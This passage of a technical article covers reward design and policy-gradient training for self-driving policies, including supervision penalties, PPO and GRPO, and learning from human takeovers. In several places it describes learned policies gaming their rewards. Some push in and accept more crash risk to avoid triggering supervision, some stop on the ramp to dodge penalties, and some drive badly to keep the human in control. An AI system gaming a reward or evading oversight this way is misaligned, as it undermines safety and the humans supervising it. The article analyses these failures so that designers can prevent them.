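Knox and colleagues developed eight sanity checks for faults of this kind and applied them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of which they examined closely. A reward that fails any of the first four checks is flawed, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

| Check | What to look for | Findings or examples in Knox and colleagues |
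|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for a style of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 publications |
| Preference order | A higher score for a trip that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 rewards score a crash halfway above staying parked |
| Indifference point | More tolerance of risk than people have | None of 9 rewards demands safer driving than a drunk US driver aged 16 or 17 |
| Learnable loophole | Bad behaviour that keeps earning points | No catastrophic cases, but one racing policy clung to the middle of the track |
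| Missing attribute | An outcome that matters but has no term | Example: passenger comfort |
| Redundant attribute | Two terms that measure the same outcome | Example: separate penalties for collisions and repair costs |
| Trial and error | Designers who adjust the reward until the policy looks right | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | No mention of the discount factor, step length or end conditions | 9 of 10 publications |

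The merging reward, as written, fails the check on preference order. Suppose a 10-kilometre trip at full speed takes five minutes and earns 3,000 points. A car that crashes halfway earns 1,500, and a parked car earns nothing. Progress minus supervision therefore scores the crash higher than staying parked, unless the developer adds a collision penalty of more than 1,500 points.

Passing that check is still a long way from safe driving. The indifference point is the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. If p is the share of trips that succeed and K is the collision penalty, it satisfies

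$$3000\,p + (1-p)(1500 - K) = 0$$

With K = 10,000, the car breaks even at about 2.8 successful trips per crash, or one collision every 33 kilometres. Raising the break-even point to a million kilometres per collision would require a K of about 300 million. Under the most cautious published reward that Knox and colleagues examined, a policy would still score above break-even if it crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk teenage drivers.

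The collision penalty also determines how much crash risk a policy can add to avoid supervision and still score higher. At the break-even weight, 30 seconds of supervision subtracts 50 points. If a collision subtracts 10,000, avoiding the trigger for that supervision raises the policy's score as long as it adds less than half a percentage point to the chance of a crash. With a collision penalty of 300 million, the limit is one in six million. A supervision weight that is small relative to the progress reward can therefore still be far too high relative to the collision penalty.

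If the collision penalty is huge, an untrained car may learn never to move, because it crashes so often. Knox and colleagues accept that this is a problem but do not think it rules out huge penalties. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty in stages until it reaches its true value.

Whether the supervision penalty counts as shaping depends on its purpose. If it represents wages, it measures an outcome the company cares about and may reasonably trade for progress. If the developer adds it to make the driving safer, it rewards something that often accompanies safety, and the policy may learn to earn the reward without driving more safely. California's figure for miles per disengagement (the distance driven for each time the automation switches off or a safety driver takes over) has a similar weakness. Knox and colleagues note that disengagements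 often prevent collisions, so safety drivers who intervene less can improve this figure while collisions become more frequent.

The example is also missing an attribute. A car that yields at half speed may hold up everyone behind it on the ramp, but the reward has no term for their time. Another attribute may be redundant. If the trigger responds to collision risk, the supervision and collision penalties overlap, and the developer has to track how much of the danger each one covers.

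Most developers would probably find w by trial and error, training with several values and keeping the one whose driving they like. As one alternative, Knox and colleagues propose expressing every outcome in money. If an hour of driving at full speed is worth $60 to the company and an hour of supervision costs $30, the weight is 30/60, or 0.5 per step, regardless of the training results. The car should then yield to avoid any supervision longer than ten seconds and otherwise push in, as long as the collision risk is the same. Collision risk can also be priced. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which is about 7 billion points in this example.

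A weight can be impossible to interpret if the description of the reward omits the step length. If driving at full speed earns one point per step, a 50-point penalty for each onset of supervision cancels the reward from five seconds of such driving with 0.1-second steps, but 20 seconds with 0.4-second steps.

### Whether a risk term can replace the penalty

A collision penalty arrives only at the moment of impact, which gives a policy little warning about the mistakes that led there. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, add a charge that grows as danger approaches. Until the drive ends, their reward at each step is, in simplified notation,

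$$r_t = p_t - \text{risk}_t - \text{rules}_t - 0.25\,\text{style}_t - 0.0625\,\text{discomfort}_t$$

Progress is the distance covered divided by the greatest distance possible in one step, as in the merging example. The rules term is 1 if the car breaks a traffic rule. The style term rises when the car strays from its desired speed or the middle of its lane, and the discomfort term covers sharp steering, acceleration and jerk. At the end of the drive, the car earns up to 50 points for a clean arrival, loses 50 for leaving the road, and loses between 25 and 50 for a collision, depending on speed. There is no penalty for running out of time, so that the car can wait for others at a junction.

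The risk term averages two penalties. One compares the car's distance from others with a fixed clearance, and the other with a clearance that depends on how both vehicles are moving. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the penalty along the road is

$$\left[\left(\frac{\text{gap}}{\text{desired gap}}\right)^4 + 1\right]^{-4}$$

This equals 1 at contact, about 0.78 at half the desired gap and 0.06 at the full desired gap, and soon vanishes beyond that. The moving clearance assumes the worst case, in which the car in front brakes as hard as it can while the car behind accelerates for 0.3 seconds and then brakes only gently. With the published settings, two cars travelling at 6 m/s need a gap of about 7.4 metres. When paths cross, the time left before a collision replaces the moving clearance.

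Abouelazm and colleagues trained policies for simulated junctions without traffic lights. They trained all the policies for the same number of steps and tested them at junctions not used in training. The table compares the complete reward with the reward without the risk term.

| Traffic density | Collisions, without → with risk term | Off-road, without → with | Successful drives, without → with |
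|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% → 19.6% | 0.2% → 7.3% | 64.0% → 73.1% |
| 0.75 | 53.9% → 30.5% | 0.1% → 8.9% | 45.5% → 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 62.7% → 38.8% | 0.0% → 12.8% | 36.3% → 48.4% |

The 21% fall in collisions that the paper reports is an average of percentage-point drops. In relative terms, collisions fell by about two fifths, but the cars left the road much more often. In the densest traffic, off-road failures rose from zero to one drive in eight, which cancelled more than half of the improvement in collisions. Abouelazm and colleagues call this increase slight and a necessary trade-off, which understates it. A plausible reason for the increase is that the risk term covers vehicles and obstacles but not the edge of the road, so a car can lower its calculated risk by swerving away from traffic.

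A term like this would still help with the merging problem, because it doesn't depend on the supervision trigger. Suppose the trigger doesn't detect the danger of pushing in, so the supervision penalty is zero. If the risk term averages 0.2 over the same 30 seconds, the car loses 60 points, more than the 50 it would lose by yielding. The risk term also needs no human in training and gives the policy more information than a trigger that is either on or off.

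The risk term does not measure human time, however. A car that cannot tell which lane the roadworks have closed may need help when no other vehicle is nearby, and its risk term could then be close to zero. The risk term also did not make the tested policies fit to drive without constant supervision. Even in the lightest traffic, the best of them collided in about one drive in five.

*CaRL* (2025) gives a reason to be wary of adding many reward terms. In its experiments, PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, failed to optimise a popular reward that summed many terms when each training update used a larger batch of data. With a reward based mainly on route completion, larger batches improved the results. Serious infractions ended the drive or multiplied the progress reward by a factor below one. A developer could likewise multiply the progress reward by 0.8 while a human supervises.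 At full speed this equals a weight of 0.2, but a car standing still under supervision loses nothing because it has no progress reward to reduce.

If a developer keeps both a risk term and a supervision penalty, the supervision weight should be lower than it would be alone. With an average risk of 0.1, the risk term deducts 30 points for pushing in, which is not enough to stop the car from doing so without a supervision penalty. The supervision penalty then has to deduct only the other 20 points over 300 steps, which lowers the break-even weight from 0.17 to about 0.07.

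## Optimising the reward with policy-gradient methods

Once the developer has written the reward, an algorithm uses it to improve the driving policy. The policy network has thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. A policy-gradient method runs the current policy many times in simulation, identifies which actions led to higher scores than expected, and adjusts θ to make those actions more likely.

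### From scores to a better policy

The quantity to raise is J(θ), the average total reward of a drive. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial chapter on policy optimisation, starts its derivation here and improves the policy by gradient ascent, which means moving θ a small step α in the direction that raises J fastest:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta_k)$$

The parameters affect J only by making some drives more likely than others. If τ is a drive, P_θ(τ) its probability and R(τ) its total reward, then

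$$J(\theta)=\sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)R(\tau), \qquad \nabla_\theta J=\sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

The second equation holds because the slope of log P is the slope of P divided by P. It is again an average over drives, so a simulator can estimate it by running some. The probability of a drive is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities of the traffic's responses. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the traffic terms drop out of the gradient because θ does not appear in them:

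$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,R(\tau)\Bigr]$$

Policy-gradient methods use only the reward's value, so the reward function does not have to be differentiable. A supervision penalty can therefore come from an on/off rule or from a person pressing the brake.

Two changes make the estimate less noisy. An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so the algorithm counts only later ones. It also subtracts V(s), the average return from that state. The result is the action's *advantage*,

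$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

where Q(s, a) is the average return if the car takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate V.

In the merging example with a supervision weight of 0.5, pushing in earns 300 points for progress over the next 30 seconds and loses 150 for supervision, leaving 150. Yielding earns 250 over the same period. A policy that pushes in 80% of the time averages 170, so pushing in has an advantage of −20 and yielding has an advantage of +80. If one parameter sets the probability of yielding through a logistic curve, one update with a step size of 0.01 raises that probability from 20% to about 23%.

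Without the subtraction, both scores would be positive, so every push-in would make pushing in more likely. The updates would still favour yielding on average because its score is higher, but about 11% of ten-merge batches contain no yielding, and each of those would shift the policy towards pushing in.

### Limiting the size of each update

The advantage estimates are for the policy that collected the data. After a large update, the car reaches states that the batch did not cover, and the estimates may no longer apply.

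Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, limit how far the policy can move. Their method, TRPO, solves

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}\,A(s,a)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s))\bigr]\le\delta$$

The fraction compares an action's new probability with its old one. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. If the KL divergence in the merge state is limited to δ = 0.01, the probability of yielding could rise from 20% to about 26% in one update.

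The theory behind TRPO guarantees improvement if the algorithm subtracts a penalty of C times the largest KL divergence in any state, where

$$C=\frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

and A_max is the largest advantage in absolute size. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes C about a hundred times larger. Schulman and colleagues found that steps this cautious would be very small, so they replaced the penalty with a fixed limit and the largest divergence with the average. The practical algorithm tends to improve steadily, but it has lost the guarantee.

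Averaging matters for supervision because the states relevant to supervision may be rare. If the merge decision accounts for one state in 200 and the update changes the policy only there, an average limit of 0.01 allows a divergence of 2 in that state. A single update could then raise the probability of yielding from 20% to 95%, or lower it just as abruptly.

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is simpler to run. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write ρ for the ratio of new to old probability and maximise

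$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\min\bigl(\rho_t A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\bigr)\bigr]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearer endpoint. With ε = 0.2, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose the car yielded in one of the sampled merges, with an advantage of +80. Raising the probability of yielding from 20% to 24% brings the ratio to 1.2 and the term to 96. At 30% the unclipped term would be 120, but the minimum stays at 96, so this sample contributes no gradient above 24%. The merges in which the car pushed in have a separate limit, and their gradient lowers the probability of pushing in until it has fallen from 80% to 64%. Over several passes through the batch, the probability of yielding can therefore reach 36%. If an update instead cut the probability of yielding to 14%, the ratio would be 0.7 and the term 56. The minimum keeps this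 lower, unclipped value, so the gradient still raises the probability of yielding.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty averaged 0.74. Without a clip or penalty, the average was −0.39, worse than random, mainly because training went badly wrong on one task. The clip is not a hard limit, and *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that it does not define a formal trust region. The same network sets the action probabilities in every state, so changes that suit other samples can move an action's probability outside the clip's range.

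### What driving research uses now

PPO is the standard choice for policies that learn to drive in simulation. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, calls it the dominant method among those that do not learn a model of their surroundings. *CaRL* used PPO to train on 300 million samples in CARLA and 500 million in nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving, on one machine with eight graphics processors. At ten samples a second, 300 million samples is almost a year of driving, so software has to supply any supervision penalty at this scale.

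*DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) also uses PPO on nuPlan, with a reward for staying close to a recorded human drive. For a simpler highway simulator, it uses soft actor-critic (SAC), which can reuse data from earlier policies. Its training simulator replays the other cars from recordings, so they never react. The simulator would be poorly suited to teaching a main-road car to let others merge, because a recorded car behind it cannot brake when the main-road car slows down.

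Large driving models that first learn by imitating humans usually train differently. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, report that most current reinforcement learning methods for refining such models build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO needs no critic. The policy proposes several plans for the same scene, the reward scores each one, and the advantage of plan i is

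$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)+\text{a small constant}}$$

*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) combines these advantages with PPO's clip and a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model. *FactorDrive* (2026) keeps the best plan and fills the rest of the group with the plans the model was most confident about, so that confident mistakes receive low advantages. The reward in *FocusDrive* (2026) covers collision avoidance, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress, but not human supervision.

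GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can cancel the weight of a supervision penalty. Suppose seven of eight plans yield and score 250, and the eighth pushes in. The eighth plan scores 240 at a penalty weight of 0.2, 150 at 0.5 and 0 at 1, but its advantage is −2.65 in all three cases. Within this group, the weight determines which plan is better but not how strongly the policy learns to prefer it. Yang and colleagues list one driving model, NoRD, that uses Dr. GRPO, a variant without this division.

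### Penalties that rarely appear

If a trigger fires in one drive in 200, a batch of 100 drives contains no penalty with probability 0.995^100, or about 61%. The policy then learns only to make progress. A batch with one penalty overstates the true rate by a factor of two. PPO's repeated passes over a batch cannot add a missing penalty. A batch needs about 600 drives to have a 95% chance of containing at least one penalty.

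GRPO has the same problem within each small group of plans. If each plan has a one in 200 chance of setting off the trigger, 96% of groups of eight contain no such plan and so provide no learning signal about supervision. Yang and colleagues note that routine scenes often give every plan nearly the same reward, which leaves almost no learning signal of any kind.

A developer can make the event more common. In *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary simulated highway traffic with scenarios designed around particular interactions, such as a car merging from a ramp. The designed scenarios gave a richer learning signal, and policies trained on fewer variations drove less safely.

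This remedy makes the training traffic unlike real traffic. If half of the training drives set off the trigger, a policy that cannot tell a dangerous merge from a harmless one will yield too often. Average supervision in hard scenarios is also far above the fleet's average, so the developer should measure supervision in ordinary traffic when comparing it with a budget.

Another option is to restart the simulator just before the trigger fires and try several actions from the same state. TRPO's "vine" method does this, using the same random numbers for every branch so that differences in the score come from the action rather than chance. It suits a rare merge, but the earlier state cannot be restored on a real road.

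### Penalties that arrive late

With 0.1-second steps, a penalty 30 seconds in the future is 300 steps away. A discount factor of 0.99 reduces its weight to about 5% (0.99^300), while a factor of 0.999 reduces it to 74%.

Discounting changes the trade-off that the developer thought the reward had set between yielding and later supervision. Suppose yielding for the next 10 seconds prevents 30 seconds of supervision that would otherwise start 30 seconds from now. The supervision weight at which yielding breaks even is 0.17 without discounting, 0.25 with a discount factor of 0.999, and 6.8 with a factor of 0.99. A developer who picked a weight of 0.5 from the undiscounted sums and then trained with a factor of 0.99 would get a car that pushes in instead of yielding.

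Canevaro and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.7 with one decision per second, which they equate to a planning horizon of about 3.3 seconds. That suits a reward for matching a recorded drive, where errors appear immediately, but a supervision penalty ten seconds away would keep under 3% of its weight. Scoring short plans has a similar effect. NAVSIM, the benchmark many GRPO papers use for rewards, simulates each plan for only a few seconds, so the score leaves out any supervision that starts later.

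Raising γ does not solve everything, because of how PPO usually estimates advantages. The critic first gives an error for each step,

$$e_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

which is negative when things turn out worse than the critic expected. The advantage then adds up later errors with shrinking weights:

$$A_t=e_t+(\gamma\lambda)\,e_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2e_{t+2}+\dots$$

The parameter λ, which is unrelated to the budget multiplier, lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.999, the weight on later temporal-difference errors halves about every 1.3 seconds, so an error 30 seconds after an action has practically no direct effect on that action's advantage estimate. The critic therefore has to learn that a tight gap tends to lead to supervision later. Once it has, V drops when the car commits to the gap, so the error appears at that point and lowers the advantage estimate of the action that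 caused it. Until the critic has learned this, a high γ mostly adds noise.

When the policy chooses actions less often, fewer decisions separate an action from a delayed penalty. Canevaro and colleagues repeat each action for ten simulation steps, or one second, during training, so a penalty that arrives 30 seconds after an action comes 30 decisions later. At γ = 0.99 per decision, the penalty keeps 74% of its weight. However, a car that chooses once a second cannot practise quick reactions.

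### Penalties that several cars set off

More than one car can be the reason a merge needs supervision. In Hickert and colleagues' rule, the main-road half of the condition holds if any car on the main road can reach the merge point in time. If three automated cars can, any one of them is enough to satisfy that half.

Charging each car the full weight w makes one supervisor cost 3w. Splitting the charge three ways gets the total right, but a car that drops back then saves its own share even though the supervisor is still needed for the other two. The developer could instead charge each car for the difference it makes, by recalculating the trigger without it:

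$$\text{charge}_i=w\,(h-h_{\text{without }i})$$

Here h is the same on/off trigger signal as in the reward. With three cars in reach, removing any one of them leaves h unchanged, so each car's penalty is zero. The penalty therefore gives no car an incentive to slow down, although supervision would end if all three did.

A shared penalty avoids this problem. Every learning car receives the same −w while the supervisor is active, and the algorithm maximises the team's total reward. Hickert and colleagues, who trained their merging policy with TRPO, penalised it at every step when the supervisor was active. Sharing the penalty gives the algorithm the correct objective, but the learning signal is noisy because a car that behaved well is still penalised for the others' behaviour.

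A better critic removes some of the noise in the advantage estimate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues) describes training a central critic on the states and actions of all the learning vehicles, while each vehicle later drives using only its own observations. If the critic's input also includes human-driven cars, it can predict the supervision they cause and subtract it from the advantage. The automated cars are then penalised mainly for the effects of their own actions. According to the survey, the problem grows exponentially with the number of vehicles, which makes training slow. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends TRPO and PPO to several agents that learn together, but a developer still has to decide what the team's reward should include.

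### When a human acts instead of the policy

The derivation assumed that every action came from the policy, which is false when a human takes over. Suppose a policy accelerates towards a closing gap 98% of the time and brakes 2% of the time, but a safety driver always steps in and brakes. A hundred such moments add a hundred braking actions to the data, whereas the policy would have braked about twice. The average is no longer over the policy's choices, so the plain gradient is wrong for those steps. Reweighting the samples to correct this would require the probability that the human would brake, which nobody knows.

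A takeover penalty can make this worse. If the software stores the penalty in the same record as the executed action, the penalty is attached to the braking. Braking then appears to produce a very low reward, so the update makes it even less likely. The table shows one takeover with a 60-point penalty.

| Moment | Policy's choice | What the car did | Record that blames the correction | Corrected record |
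|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step before takeover | Accelerate | Accelerate | 1 point | 1 − 60 = −59 points |
| First human step | Accelerate | Brake | 0.9 − 60 = −59.1 points | 0.9 points, left out of the policy gradient |
| Second human step | Accelerate | Brake | 0.8 points | 0.8 points, left out of the policy gradient |

Wu and colleagues store the penalty with the first human action. Their reasoning is that the policy should avoid the state in which a human had to step in, but their critic scores pairs of states and actions. It learns from the target

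$$r_t+\gamma\,Q\bigl(s_{t+1},\pi(s_{t+1})\bigr)$$

so it attaches the penalty to the human's action in the takeover state. When it scores the mistake one step earlier, it looks up the value of what the *policy* would have done next, and that action never received a penalty. The charge reaches the mistake only if the network generalises from one action to the other, or once the policy has started to copy the human.

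Their method works anyway, probably because it does not rely on the critic for human-controlled steps. On those steps, the policy trains to copy the human's action. HI-TD3, a baseline with the same kind of penalty but no copying, learned more slowly than the other human-guided methods in their left-turn task. That fits the explanation, although copying would help even if the penalty were in the right place.

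The simplest fix is to mask the human's steps, multiplying each step's term in the policy update by 1 if the policy was in control and by 0 if a human was. The rewards from the human's steps still count towards the returns of earlier actions, so if the human rescues the car and then drives well, the mistake that led to the rescue gets credit for the human's driving. Masking therefore needs either a penalty large enough to outweigh that credit or a return that stops at the takeover.

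Masking also discards the human's demonstration, but storing both the human's action and the policy's preserves it. The policy can then learn to copy the human's action, and its own rejected action can carry a penalty, optionally scaled by how far the two differ. However, the stored reward and next state still come from the human's action. Nobody observed the outcome of the rejected action, so the record shows that a human overruled it but not that it would have caused a crash.

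Moving the takeover penalty to the last step before the human acted puts it on an action the policy chose. That action may not have caused the takeover, since a driver who needs a second to react takes over ten steps after the mistake. But if a takeover follows whatever the car does in those last steps, the critic learns to predict the penalty there, and the last action's advantage is close to zero. The expected return drops at the mistake, where a penalty ten steps later still has about 90% of its weight at γ = 0.99.

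*Off-policy* actor-critic methods, such as TD3 and SAC, can learn from actions that the current policy did not choose. The critic estimates Q(s, a) from stored records, whoever produced them, and the actor, which is the policy, shifts towards actions with high estimates. Wu and colleagues build on TD3. Because these methods keep old records, they can replay one rare takeover many times, whereas PPO discards each batch after a few passes.

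Policy-gradient methods do not repair a misplaced penalty, as Wu and colleagues' critic shows. They also depend on the critic's estimates for untried actions. If a human always prevents the car from accelerating into a gap, the training data never include the result, so nothing corrects an estimate that is too high. TD3 reduces this error by training two critics and using the lower estimate, but it cannot supply the missing data. How different algorithms respond to overridden actions over a long training run is a separate question that affects whether the final policy is safe.

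### A training procedure and the curves to watch

A developer using PPO could proceed as follows.

1. Start from a policy that already drives fairly well, for example one trained to copy human drivers.
2. Run a batch of drives that mixes ordinary traffic with scenarios designed to set off the trigger.
3. At each step, record the state, the policy's action and its probability, the executed action, and who was in control. Store progress, supervision and collisions as separate numbers.
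4. Move each takeover penalty to the last step on which the policy was in control. Leave charges for supervision time on the steps where the trigger was active.
5. Update the critic and calculate the advantages, with a discount factor that suits the delay between a mistake and its penalty.
6. Mask the human-controlled steps, add a term for copying the human's actions, and make several clipped passes over the batch. Stop early if the KL divergence grows too large.
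7. Every few updates, test the policy in ordinary traffic with learning switched off. Repeat the whole run with several random seeds.

Total reward is the least informative training curve, because it can rise when the car drives faster, needs less supervision or stops on the ramp to avoid a large penalty. Progress, supervision time, takeovers and collisions should therefore be plotted separately. The car has probably learned to wait if supervision falls to zero and progress falls with it. If collisions rise as supervision falls, the developer should check the trigger before training further.

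The supervision curve needs far more data than the others. When the trigger fires in one drive in 200, most batches of 100 drives contain no triggers, and several such batches in a row can look like success. Estimating that rate with a standard error of one tenth of its value takes about 20,000 drives.

Two further curves, KL divergence and the randomness of the policy's actions, show whether the algorithm itself is working. A sudden jump in KL divergence means an update has changed the policy sharply, and the developer should look at rare states separately because an average can hide them. According to OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization* page, PPO policies usually become less random as training goes on and can get stuck with a mediocre solution. A car that learns to push in before it receives its first penalty may stop trying to yield. Once it yields in only 1% of merges, more than a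 third of 100-merge batches contain no example of yielding, the better choice.

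## Training on takeovers by human drivers

A learning algorithm can use both the timing of a takeover, which suggests that the policy had made a mistake, and the human's actions afterwards, which suggest how to correct it. Either can mislead, because a driver may take over without good reason or brake much harder than necessary. Training methods differ in how much they rely on each. They also have little data to learn from, because a person must watch every step. The longest road run described below lasted 100,000 steps.

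### Ending the drive at the takeover

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018) claims the first demonstration of deep reinforcement learning on a real car. The car, a two-seat electric Renault Twizy with one forward-facing camera, had to stay in its lane on a 250-metre stretch of road. The policy network started from random parameters and chose a steering angle and a target speed. The reward was forward speed. When the car left its lane and could not recover, the safety driver took control, which ended the episode. While the driver returned the car to the middle of the lane, the computer updated the policy.

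The policy learned to follow the lane in a few episodes. Each takeover counted mainly against the actions just before it, because the discount factor was 0.9 and a reward 20 steps ahead kept only 12% of its weight. This discount factor suits lane keeping, where the effect of a bad steering angle appears almost at once, but it does not suit merging.

Having a person in the car limited what the policy could learn. Exploration adds random noise to the policy's actions, and more noise covers more situations but makes the car harder for a safety driver to anticipate. When other drivers wanted to use the road, the safety driver undid the episode, so the policy learned little about traffic. How readily the driver takes over probably matters too, since in simulation a stricter rule for ending episodes led to a better policy. A lane-keeping task cannot show whether a car trained this way would avoid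 difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in the UK, to prolong its episodes, though the paper acknowledges that it might.

### Penalising the takeover and copying the driver

Later methods continued the drive after a takeover and also learned from the human's actions. In *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) let people correct a policy in real time during training. They report that this sped up learning and improved the policy, and that participants needed no particular driving expertise.

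The group's other 2021 method, PHIL, combines the 10-point onset penalty with copying the human's actions. In the training runs, a model of a human driver, built with data from people driving a simulator, took over instead of a person. Wu and colleagues used the model so that every algorithm received the same help, under conditions set by hand. The comparison therefore tests how algorithms use takeovers, but not how real people time them.

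The two tasks in the CARLA simulator were turning left across traffic that never yields and steering through a dense highway jam. PHIL matched the other methods' best final result within 50 episodes on the turn and 220 in the jam. In 50 test drives, it covered an average of 21.28 metres of the left turn, against 20.70 for the driver model used to train it. With extra vehicles in the jam, PHIL averaged 77.3 metres, the driver model 75.2, and an older method, IA-TD3, 78.4, although the paper reports that PHIL drove the longest distances.

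PHIL's main innovation is to choose which human actions to study. The software replays stored steps, and a human action gets extra priority according to how much better the critic rates it than the policy's own choice:

$$\text{extra priority}=\exp\bigl[Q(s,a_{\text{human}})-Q(s,a_{\text{policy}})\bigr]$$

The extra priority is about 2.7 if the critic rates the human's action 1 point better, and about 0.14 if it rates the action 2 points worse.

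To test this filter, Wu and colleagues replaced a third of the driver model's corrections with random actions without changing the timing of the takeovers. IA-TD3, which penalises takeovers and copies every correction, lost an average of 2.1% of its distance. HI-TD3, which penalises takeovers but copies nothing, gained 3.6%. PHIL barely changed. The differences are small, but they suggest that bad corrections harm a policy mainly when it copies them. However, ignoring the corrections made HI-TD3 learn slowly.

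### Learning without a task reward

A developer can also drop the progress reward and have the policy learn everything from the human. HACO, a copilot method from 2022, and PE-RLHF, by Huang and colleagues, both do this. Without the takeover penalty, HACO's policy headed for the edge of the road. PE-RLHF bases the penalty on how far the policy's action differs from the human's.

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, describe a simpler version called PVP, which they first presented in 2023. At each step of a takeover, the software records the human's action and the action the policy would have taken. It then trains the critic to give the human's action a value of +1 and the policy's a value of −1, by minimising

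$$\bigl(Q(s,a_{\text{human}})-1\bigr)^2+\bigl(Q(s,a_{\text{policy}})+1\bigr)^2$$

These labels spread to the steps on which nobody intervened, through the usual rule that an action is worth the discounted value of the state it leads to:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

Peng and colleagues tried a seemingly simpler reward, giving the policy +1 when the human acts and −1 when the human overrules it. The policy learned nothing useful, however much people helped. The algorithm cannot use the −1 because nobody observes where the overruled action would have led. That leaves the +1, which the policy can get by driving badly enough to keep the human in control.

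PVP's own formula has a milder form of this problem. Suppose the merging car pushes into a tight gap and the human brakes. In that state, braking is then worth +1 and accelerating −1. The rule for spreading values backwards uses the best next action, so with γ = 0.99, the step that took the car into the gap is worth 0.99. The car learns to brake once it is in the gap, but not to stay out of it. If the software uses the policy's next action instead of the best one, the −1 also spreads backwards, but only until the policy has learned to brake.

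Peng and colleagues tested PVP with people using a gamepad, a steering wheel or a keyboard. The tasks ranged from grid puzzles to driving in MetaDrive, CARLA and the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. PVP learned faster than TD3, even though only TD3 received a reward, and users found PVP more user-friendly than other methods that involve a human.

A driver who watches throughout should also keep the training safe. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, cite a bound from the paper on HAIM-DRL, an earlier method with a human mentor. It limits the expected cumulative probability of failure during training:

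$$V\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon+\kappa+\frac{\gamma\varepsilon^2}{1-\gamma}K'\right)$$

Here ε is the probability that the human's action is unsafe, κ is the probability that the human fails to respond to an unsafe action by the policy, and K′ reflects how much the human tolerates. If γ = 0.99 and ε and κ are both 0.001, the first two terms add up to 0.2. If ε and κ are both 0.01, they add up to 2, which makes the bound uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The bound applies only to the car under human supervision, not to the policy driving alone.

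### RLIF: the takeover as the only reward

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that people often find it easier to spot a mistake than to correct it well. For example, a safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a collision. A policy trained to copy the driver learns to brake hard, when it should have avoided the situation. The paper also notes that HACO assumes an optimal human expert, whereas RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback) does not.

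RLIF's reward contains nothing except the takeover:

$$r_t=\begin{cases}-1&\text{if the human takes over at the next step}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The human can take over as often as necessary, drive for a few steps, and then hand back control. An off-policy algorithm trains on all the steps, including the human's, and can start from a few demonstrations.

In the merging example, suppose the human brakes five seconds after the car commits to the tight gap. With 0.1-second steps and γ = 0.99, committing to the gap has a value of −0.99^50, or about −0.61. Yielding leads to no takeover and has a value of 0. The car therefore learns to yield, even if no human ever showed it how. But a car that never leaves the ramp also scores 0, unless someone takes over because it is standing still. The car has to learn everything that matters about driving, including the need to get somewhere, from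 the human's takeovers.

#### When the human is assumed to intervene

RLIF does not need good corrections, but it does need informative timing. Luo and colleagues give the human two separate abilities, a policy for acting (π_exp) and a sense of how well things are going (Q_ref). The probability of a takeover is

$$P(\text{takeover})=\begin{cases}\beta&\text{if }Q_{\text{ref}}(s,\pi_{\text{exp}}(s))>Q_{\text{ref}}(s,\pi(s))+\delta\\1-\beta&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

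The human usually steps in when their own action looks better than the policy's by more than a margin δ. A small δ describes a supervisor who steps in over minor differences. Luo and colleagues suggest a β of about 0.95, meaning the human misses 5% of the bad steps and interrupts 5% of the acceptable ones. In a car that makes ten decisions a second, this would cause an unnecessary takeover about every two seconds, so the value cannot apply to driving unchanged.

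#### How far the result can fall short

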